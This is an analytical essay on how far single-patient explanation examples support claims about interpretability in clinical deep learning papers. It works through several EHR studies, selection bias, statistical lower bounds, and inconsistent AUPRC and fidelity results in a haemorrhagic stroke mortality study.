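In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained models on 216,221 hospital stays at two US medical centres. Their example is a woman with metastatic breast cancer. A day after admission, the model estimated her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a simpler early-warning score. She died ten days after admission. Her record had 175,639 items, and the highlighted ones included notes about cancerous fluid and infection around her lungs, her antibiotics, and a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure sores.

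Rajkomar and colleagues stress that the models picked the highlighted text, with no manual selection, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the patient. The highlights come from attention models trained separately on each type of data, whereas the accuracy results come from a combination of three kinds of model. The figure therefore doesn't explain the model whose accuracy the paper reports. Rajkomar and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and ask for more research on whether the approach works for all predictions and helps clinicians. That is a fair description, although they also suggest that clinicians could use such highlights to check whether a prediction rests on credible facts.

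In *MGP-AttTCN*, Rosnati and Fortuin (2021) chose their patient at random, which is better. Their model predicts sepsis from MIMIC-III records. It estimates a value for every variable at every hour, then applies attention weights to the hours and the variables. In the example, a fast heart rate raised the predicted risk and a low prothrombin time (a measure of how quickly blood clots) lowered it. One clinician found this plausible. Rosnati and Fortuin take this as "demonstrating" that the weights can help build trust, and conclude that doctors could use the displays to decide whether to trust each prediction.

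One clinician and one patient are weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper also mentions, as an interesting detail, that nobody had measured the low prothrombin values and the model had estimated them from the patient's other measurements. This could mislead a doctor, who might see "prothrombin time" highlighted and look for a laboratory result that didn't exist. In a separate experiment, removing the weights on the hours barely changed the model's accuracy on the researchers' own sepsis labels. Rosnati and Fortuin say these weights are still useful for interpretability, but their evidence is the same patient.

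In *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025) used reports on 231 Italian patients. One example patient had an 86% predicted risk of dying within 29 months. They attribute this risk mainly to heart disease and certain drugs, because the sentences mentioning these had high attention weights (0.081 and 0.069). If the weights sum to 1, as they normally do, these two make up only 15% of the attention. Attention weights also can't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the predicted risk.

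To their credit, Paolo and colleagues looked beyond one patient and averaged the attention on each type of information over the dataset. They also retrained the model on shuffled survival data and compared its attention maps with the originals. The average cosine similarity (1 if two maps have the same pattern) was 0.578, which they read as a substantial difference. This result would be more informative if they had also compared two models trained on the unshuffled data, since attention can vary a lot between training runs.

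Finally, four experts rated their agreement with the highlights for four patients on a scale from 0 to 4. Paolo and colleagues report "67.2%" agreement and describe the other 32.8% as divergent views. The 67.2% may be the experts' total score as a share of the maximum, since 43 points out of a possible 64 gives that figure. If so, the average rating was 2.7, between "neutral" and "agree", and experts who answered "neutral" every time would have scored 50%.

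### What one success says about other patients

Suppose researchers have a fair test that each patient's explanation either passes or fails. For example, an explanation passes if removing the features it highlights lowers the predicted risk more than removing the same number of random features. Let $p$ be the share of all patients whose explanations pass. If the researchers draw $n$ patients at random, the chance that all $n$ explanations pass is $p^n$.

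The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With one patient, the bound is $0.05^{1/1} = 0.05$. A single success is therefore compatible with an explanation that fails for 95% of patients. To find how many successes it takes to raise the bound to 95%, solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

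So it takes 59 successes out of 59. The bound rises quickly at first and then slowly:

| Patients, all passing | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One failure raises the number needed for a 95% bound from 59 to 93.

Showing only that the highlights do better than chance takes fewer patients. Five successes out of five are enough, because the bound of 55% is above the roughly 50% success rate that random highlights would have against another random set. But a hospital that wants to rely on the explanation for each patient needs the stronger claim.

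None of the three published examples provides even the 5% bound for faithfulness, because none of the papers ran a removal test on its example. At best, each example shows that the highlights looked sensible for one patient.

### Choosing the best example

The calculation assumes that the patient was chosen at random, but authors usually look through several patients to find a clear illustration. Suppose an explanation method is worthless, but 30% of its maps look sensible by luck. The chance that ten maps all look wrong is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so an author who views ten maps has about a 97% chance of finding a sensible one to publish.

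This can happen without dishonesty. The author may sincerely think that the other nine were unclear, or may be choosing between colour scales, training runs or versions of the model instead of patients. Each additional option makes it more likely that one example will look convincing by chance.

It is realistic to assume that worthless maps can look sensible. Nauta and colleagues cite research showing that image heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the prediction model. For patient records, a program that highlights the most abnormal laboratory values would probably look sensible much more than 30% of the time.

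Choosing which patient to show can remove nearly all of an example's value as evidence. Suppose half of explanation methods are good and half are worthless, and that good methods produce sensible maps for 90% of patients and worthless ones for 30%. A sensible map from one randomly chosen patient raises the probability that the method is good from 50% to 75%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If researchers instead publish the best map from ten randomly chosen patients, a good method will almost certainly supply a sensible one, but a worthless method will also do so 97% of the time. The published map then raises the probability only to about 51%.

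Rosnati and Fortuin chose their patient at random, which avoids most of this problem. Their example is therefore better evidence than one chosen for clarity, but it still covers only one patient.

### Knowing how the story ends

Readers of a single-patient example usually know what happened to the patient, which makes the highlights more convincing. Laboratories commonly set a normal range that covers 95% of healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Intensive-care patients are seriously ill and have many more tests, so almost every record contains abnormal values. Once readers know that the patient died, nearly any of these values looks like a reason for the death.

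For example, the early-warning score for the woman with breast cancer relied most on her albumin (a blood protein), blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white blood cell count. A doctor who knew that she had died could easily accept these as reasons too, although this score gave her less than half the risk that the deep learning model did. Both lists sound right, so we can't use their plausibility to judge which model assessed her condition better.

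Her death doesn't confirm the explanation either. A risk of 19.9% was high in a dataset where 2.3% of stays ended in death, but if the model was well calibrated, about four out of five patients with that risk survived. Some of the survivors probably had similar highlights. If the paper had shown one of them, readers might have taken the highlights as evidence that the model could detect serious illness, or dismissed them as a false alarm.

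The highlights also should not be judged against the patient's outcome, because an explanation should account for the model's prediction. If a model gives a patient a 2% risk of death and the patient dies, a faithful explanation will highlight whatever led to the low estimate, and will look absurd to anyone who knows the outcome.

A simple precaution is to show readers the highlights for two patients with similar predicted risks, one who died and one who survived, without saying which one died. If readers find both sets of highlights equally convincing, the highlights don't explain why only one patient died.

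### One patient can refute a general claim

A single case can disprove a general claim but can't prove it. If a developer says that the highlighted features always matter more than random ones, one patient for whom they matter less is enough to disprove the claim. Even a hundred patients for whom they matter more wouldn't prove it, because the next patient could be an exception.

This asymmetry applies only to claims about every patient. If the developer claims that the highlights work for 95% of patients, some failures are expected. Even if the claim is true, two randomly chosen patients would include at least one failure about 10% of the time. A failed test could also come from a software bug or a badly chosen replacement value, so the experimenter should rule these out before blaming the explanation method.

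An explanation of one patient can also show that a model is capable of a certain behavior. For example, if the explanation highlights a laboratory value that nobody measured, that is enough to show that the model can highlight unmeasured values, even if it doesn't do so for other patients.

### Fourteen methods and two patients

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses two patients to argue against most existing explanation methods and for a newer kind. The paper's model predicts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours and updates its prediction every five minutes. A full week of data has 2,016 time steps and 231 features. Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods, including integrated gradients, several relatives of SHAP, and RETAIN.

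Yadav and Subbian chose the two patients because each had a complete week of data and more than one period of circulatory failure. It is good that they state this rule, but it doesn't select typical patients. The test set has 2.44 million predictions across 5,069 stays, which averages about 40 hours of predictions per stay, much less than a week. They used a second patient to show that the failures were not isolated, and they go on to call the failures "systemic".

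Two patients can support some of their conclusions:

| Conclusion | Can two patients support it? |
|---|---|
| Nine of the methods produce a separate map for every time step, with no clear way to combine them | Yes, though it follows from how the methods work and needs no patients |
| A map can change sharply within five minutes | Yes, because one case shows that it can happen |
| Some maps for one moment give importance to later measurements | Yes, but not what causes it |
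| These failures are systemic | No, except for the first one |
| Methods that learn a mask are more reliable | No |

A week of data produces 2,016 × 2,016 × 231 scores, or about 939 million, for each possible outcome. No clinician could use this many without a summary.

The sudden changes are harder to interpret. Yadav and Subbian compared two neighbouring time steps for each patient and reasoned that a patient's condition shouldn't change much in five minutes. But a new laboratory result could arrive in that time, and if it changed the prediction, a faithful explanation should change too. The paper also describes both patients as already in circulatory failure at the chosen moments. If that is accurate, the maps explain predictions that the model wasn't meant to make, because its task is to predict failure in patients who are not yet in it.

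The importance given to later measurements is the clearest case of one example refuting a claim. Yadav and Subbian designed the model so that each prediction can use only past and present data. Changing a later measurement therefore shouldn't affect an earlier prediction, and its importance should be zero, but it wasn't. The error could be in the explanation methods, in how the software combined scores from different predictions, or in the model itself. Examining more patients wouldn't show which, but changing one later value and checking whether the earlier prediction changes would at least test the model.

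Other apparent faults in the explanations may not be faults. The gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. Yadav and Subbian consider this uninformative, but it would be faithful if the model relied mostly on the latest values. They also criticise RETAIN because its weights became large only after the failure had begun, but RETAIN is a separate model, so its weights can't show what their model used.

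The conclusion in favour of masks is the weakest. DynaMask and ExtremalMask learn which parts of the record they can hide without changing the prediction much. For both patients, their maps were smoother and showed more importance shortly before circulatory failure. But DynaMask's training rewards smooth maps, so smoothness shows only that the training worked. A smooth map can also be less faithful if the model reacts sharply to a sudden drop in blood pressure. Even if the masks had passed a removal test for two randomly chosen patients, the lower bound on their success rate would be 22%.

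Yadav and Subbian describe their evaluation as qualitative and intend it for developers, not for clinicians making bedside decisions. It gives developers a useful list of problems to look for. To learn how common those problems are, Yadav and Subbian could have drawn a few hundred of the 5,069 stays at random, compared how much the maps and the predictions changed between time steps, and run a removal test for each method.

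### Good uses of a single patient

The least controversial use of a single-patient explanation is to show what the output looks like. A reader of Rajkomar and colleagues' paper can see at once that the display marks words in notes as well as drugs and nursing records, which would be tedious to describe. Choosing a clear example is fine for this purpose, as long as the caption labels it as an illustration.

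Explanations of single patients are also useful for finding bugs. One highlight on "comfort measures only" is enough reason to check the whole dataset for a data leak. The unmeasured prothrombin values could prompt a developer to mark every estimated value on the screen. When a highlight looks wrong, either the model or the explanation may be at fault, and Nauta and colleagues note that a reader can't tell which by looking at the map. A removal test on that patient is a sensible next step.

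An odd example can also suggest a hypothesis. In Paolo and colleagues' example, sentences giving the patient's weight and height had high attention. This might mean that the model had learned to detect weight loss, a common sign of advanced cancer, or only that such sentences appear in a certain kind of report. Weight and height also had high attention on average across the dataset, so the pattern was not limited to this patient. Paolo and colleagues would still need to remove this information from the reports to see whether it affects the predictions.

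Sometimes the question is about one patient. A hospital investigating why an alarm failed to go off needs to know what the model did with that patient's record, and a removal test on the record is direct evidence. But the test doesn't show that the same explanation method works as well for other patients.

### Reporting examples fairly

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from 2026, asks that claims about explanations match the evidence. For papers that show individual patients, this could work as follows:

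1. Decide how to choose the patients before looking at any explanations, and publish the rule. The simplest rule is a random draw.
2. Draw separately from correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct reassurances. When the event is rare, a single random draw will nearly always give a patient who was never in danger.
3. Run a removal test on the whole test set and rank the patients by their scores. Show a patient from the middle of the ranking and one from near the bottom.
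4. Report the average for the whole test set, with a random baseline and a confidence interval.
5. State how many maps, models and display settings the authors looked at before choosing the figure.

The fourth step is the most important, and many measures exist for it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 relevant publications and sorted their evaluation methods into 41 groups. Authors should choose their measure in advance, along with the rule for selecting patients.

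A good caption can be short. For a model tested on 1,000 patients, it might read: "We drew this patient at random from the correct alarms. Removing the highlighted features lowered the predicted risk by 0.09 more than removing random ones. The average difference for all 1,000 patients was 0.12, but for 320 of them, removing the highlighted features lowered the risk by less than removing random ones."

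## How well does one stroke study support its claims?

*Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (Feng, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) concludes that attention can explain mortality predictions based on electronic health records (EHRs) for patients with haemorrhagic stroke, in which a blood vessel in the brain bursts. It supports this with feature-removal tests, a comparison of three models and an explanation for one patient, so it is a useful worked example of how to check all three kinds of evidence.

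The study does several things well. Feng and colleagues ran removal tests on more than a single patient, and they tested the least important features as well as the most important ones. They also applied SHAP to their attention model, which allows a fair comparison between the two explanation methods. They published all the scores, including some that contradict their summary.

### The data and the models

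The models use data from the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay in MIMIC-III to predict whether the patient will die in the following six days. After removing inconsistent records, Feng and colleagues had 2,089 stays, of which about 14% ended in death. They then discarded 1,475 survivors to balance the classes, which left 614 stays, half of which ended in death.

Discarding survivors makes the predicted risks too high. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations in which models trained this way strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome. The original data had 5.8 survivors for each death, and the balanced data had one. If the discarded survivors were a random selection, the model overstates the odds of death by a factor of about 5.8, so a predicted risk of 80% would mean a real risk of about 41%. AUROC is largely unaffected because it depends only on how the model ranks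 patients.

Each patient has 364 inputs, of which 168 are hourly values of seven vital signs over 24 hours. The other 196 are mostly the minimum, maximum, median and mean of laboratory and chart values, along with other illnesses, age, gender and race. Feng and colleagues first trained a transformer on the vital signs alone to predict eight hours of readings from the previous twelve. A final attention layer combines the transformer's output with the other 196 features, and Feng and colleagues use this layer's raw weights as importance scores.

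| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 ± 0.009 | 0.968 ± 0.002 |
| LSTM | 0.817 ± 0.002 | 0.972 ± 0.001 |
| Attention model | 0.849 ± 0.028 | 0.973 ± 0.010 |

These results come from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The attention model's AUROC is 0.027 higher, but it is hard to tell whether the difference is real. With about 61 stays in each part, chance alone should make AUROC vary by about 0.05 between parts. The LSTM's ± 0.002 is about twenty times smaller than that, so the ± values probably measure something else, but the paper doesn't define them.

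### An AUPRC that is too high

An AUPRC of 0.97 is impossible for this model on balanced data. McDermott and colleagues give a formula that links AUPRC to AUROC and the share of positive cases, and it implies an upper limit. For a given AUROC $A$ and equal classes, AUPRC is highest when a share $A$ of the positive cases rank above every negative case and the rest rank below every negative case. Precision is then 1 until recall reaches $A$, and $u/(1+u)$ at any higher recall $u$, which gives

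$$\text{AUPRC}_{\max} = A + \int_A^1 \frac{u}{1+u}\,du = 1 - \ln\frac{2}{1+A}.$$

The limit is 0.92 for an AUROC of 0.849, 0.91 for the logistic regression and 0.90 for the LSTM, so all three reported values are too high.

The most likely explanation is that Feng and colleagues calculated AUPRC on unbalanced data and counted survival as the positive outcome. About 86% of the original patients survived. At that rate, with bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.85 gives an AUPRC of about 0.97, which matches the paper. Counting deaths as positive at their original rate of 14% would not explain the result, because the highest possible AUPRC would then be 0.87.

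The removal tests support the same conclusion. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. When Feng and colleagues replaced the features with the most attention, AUROC fell to about 0.49, which is no better than guessing, but AUPRC fell only to about 0.88. On balanced data, AUPRC should also have been near 0.5.

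If this explanation is right, the AUPRC values measure how well the models identify survivors, and a model with no skill would score 0.86. The three models' scores of 0.968 to 0.973 are then little evidence of how well they identify the patients who will die.

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Feng and colleagues call their two removal scores Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. For Fidelity+, they replace the $k$ most important features with random values and measure the fall in AUROC, AUPRC or predicted probability. A larger fall is better. For Fidelity−, they replace the $k$ least important features, and a smaller fall is better. The paper gives the changes as negative numbers, which appear here as falls:

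| Model and ranking | Fidelity+: AUROC | Fidelity+: AUPRC | Fidelity+: probability | Fidelity−: AUROC | Fidelity−: AUPRC | Fidelity−: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attention model, attention | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
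| Attention model, SHAP | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The best-supported result is in the fourth row. Replacing the features with the most attention reduced the model's performance to chance, while replacing the same number with the least attention changed almost nothing. Attention therefore separated the features this model used from those it didn't. Feng and colleagues edited the inputs, not the attention weights, so their result can't come from redistributing attention, as Joshi and Hauskrecht's could.

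The paper doesn't report a random baseline, which would have been a harder test than the least important features. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of explanations for models of networks such as molecules, the method GNNExplainer had a Fidelity+ of 0.497 on one artificial dataset, while random scores reached 0.490. Even a fair margin over random doesn't guarantee that Fidelity+ ranks explanations correctly. In one experiment in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Fidelity+ was highest for an explanation that lacked half of the correct one.

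Fidelity− is also a weaker test here than in the survey, where it means keeping only the important features and removing everything else, much like sufficiency. Feng and colleagues describe it in similar terms, but they replace only the $k$ least important features and don't report $k$. If $k$ was 20, the model still had 344 of its 364 inputs, so a fall of zero shows only that the 20 lowest-ranked features were unimportant.

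### Does attention surpass SHAP?

Feng and colleagues write that their attention-based method "surpasses the SHAP-based method in terms of fidelity". They support this by comparing attention on the attention model with SHAP on the other two models. When both methods were applied to the attention model, SHAP produced larger falls in AUROC (0.40 against 0.36) and probability (0.29 against 0.25), while attention did better on AUPRC (0.09 against 0.07) and on all three Fidelity− measures.

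Even the comparison across models doesn't fully support the claim. The paper says the attention model has the best Fidelity+ on all three measures, but the largest fall in probability, 0.40, is for SHAP applied to the logistic regression.

Most of the differences between attention and SHAP on the attention model are hard to interpret. Replacing the features that each method ranked highest left the model with AUROCs of about 0.49 and 0.45. Both are close to guessing, so the test can't show which method found the more important features. Replacing fewer features would separate the two methods better. Attention beats SHAP on Fidelity+ only in AUPRC, the measure that doesn't fit the balanced data.

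Attention's advantage on Fidelity− may partly come from the random replacement values. SHAP gives a feature a score near zero if the patient's value is typical, even if an unusual value would change the prediction a lot. Suppose a logistic regression has a coefficient of 4 for blood pressure, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. For a patient with a value of 0.5, blood pressure gets a SHAP score of zero and ranks last. Replacing 0.5 with a random 0.9 then raises the predicted odds of death about fivefold, so the ranking looks wrong. This probably explains why replacing SHAP's least important features lowered the logistic regression's AUROC by 0.09, while replacing those with the smallest coefficients lowered it by 0.00.

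Neither method seems clearly better. Feng and colleagues come close to saying this in their discussion, where they write that attention "performs similarly to other post hoc explanation methods". The evidence for gradient-weighted attention is stronger. Fan and colleagues compared it with SHAP on the same models, and it did better in five of six model-task pairs. It would do at least that well only about 11% of the time if each method were equally likely to do better on each pair. Feng and colleagues used raw attention weights, so this result doesn't apply to their explanations.

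### Why fidelity scores from different models can't rank explanations

Feng and colleagues also conclude from their model's higher Fidelity+ that it offers "more precise explanations" than the baselines. But under any good ranking, removing the top-ranked features will reduce the prediction more in a model that relies on a few features than in one that relies on many.

*Normalized AOPC* demonstrates this with two linear models of four yes/no features. Both give an output of 1 when all four features are present. One gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In a linear model like these, the weights are a perfect explanation. Removing the features from largest to smallest produces these falls:

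| Features removed | Model with spread-out weights | Model with concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are exactly right, but the second gets a better score. Feng and colleagues compared such scores across models, as did eleven studies that the paper found at leading machine learning venues.

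Trained networks show the same problem. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) used integrated gradients to explain two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that detect toxic comments. They masked the highest-ranked words one by one until the model's classification changed, and gave a higher fidelity score when fewer words were needed. The models were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's classification never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a non-toxic comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa may therefore have scored low because it correctly kept classifying these comments as non-toxic.

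Feng and colleagues' table suggests that the model had more effect than the explanation method. When SHAP ranked the features for all three models, AUROC fell by 0.22 for the logistic regression, 0.25 for the LSTM and 0.40 for the attention model. Switching from SHAP to attention on the attention model changed the fall by only 0.04. The larger fall with attention than with SHAP on the other models is therefore probably due more to differences between the models than to attention as an explanation method.

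The logistic regression also has the lowest Fidelity+ on AUROC, 0.07, when inputs are ranked by its own coefficients. Those coefficients describe exactly how the model responds to each input, so the low score is not evidence that the model is hard to explain.

### The patient who died

The paper illustrates its explanations with one patient whose death the model predicted correctly. A figure shows the 20 attributes, out of 364, that received the most attention and compares the patient's values with those in the rest of the dataset. Feng and colleagues draw three conclusions from it.

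They observe that the important attributes are physiological, such as the motor score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient responds to commands or pain. This is plausible, since the same scale was among the important predictors in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Prediction Model*, a study of brain haemorrhage in patients with low platelet counts. But most of the 364 inputs are vital signs, laboratory values or chart values, so 20 chosen at random would also be mostly physiological.

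The study also notes that the highlighted vital signs tend to come from later hours, and infers that the patient was deteriorating "in the final stage". But the data cover only the first 24 hours of the stay and the patient died later, so these are the last hours of the first day, not of the patient's life. Attention to late readings also doesn't show that the patient was getting worse, because the model may give more weight to recent readings for every patient, including those who recover. The readings themselves could show a decline without attention weights.

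Finally, Feng and colleagues report that all 20 highlighted values lie outside the normal distribution for the dataset, and they take this as a sign that the patient was in an abnormal state. This would be more informative if they had reported how many of the other 344 values were also abnormal. The 20 values may not be separate findings, since the inputs include four summaries of the same laboratory test and 24 hourly readings of the same vital sign. Some may be estimates that the researchers used to fill gaps in the data.

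The paper doesn't explain how this patient was chosen, and it doesn't show a survivor or a patient whose outcome the model got wrong. It also doesn't report any clinician's rating of the highlights, so the figure can serve only as an illustration.

### Tests that would settle each claim

| Claim | Added test |
|---|---|
| The attention model predicts death best | Compare the models on the same test patients at the original death rate, count death as the positive outcome, and give a confidence interval for each difference |
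| Attention finds the features that the model uses | State $k$, try several values, add a random baseline and repeat with a second replacement rule |
| Attention is more faithful than SHAP | Compare both on the attention model only, replace few enough features to keep AUROC well above 0.5, and give a confidence interval for the difference |
| The attention model is easier to explain than the others | Rescale each model's scores by the lowest and highest that any ranking could reach |
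| Late vital signs reveal deterioration | Compare attention by hour in patients who died and patients who survived, then replace late readings with the same patient's earlier ones |
| Attention picks out abnormal values | Compare the share of abnormal values among highlighted and other attributes, over all patients |
| The explanations are clear to clinicians | Have several clinicians rate real and decoy highlights for randomly chosen patients, without knowing which are real |

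Several of these tests follow the removal tests by Yeo and colleagues, who also split their data by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Feng and colleagues count intensive-care stays and don't say whether they kept all of a patient's stays in the same set.

The attention model was trained on a sample in which half the patients died, so it also needs testing at other hospitals before anyone shows its risk estimates to clinicians. In a study of patients with brain haemorrhage and low platelets, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.764 at a hospital in China. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which covers neurological intensive care more broadly, AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.801 on an outside database. Only 30.3% of the patients that model flagged as high risk in the outside database died in hospital.

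Rescaling the fidelity scores takes more computation than any other test of the removal results. It would require about 660,000 model runs per patient for 364 features, using the search settings that were enough for most datasets in *Normalized AOPC*. Feng and colleagues could avoid this computation by dropping the comparison between models.
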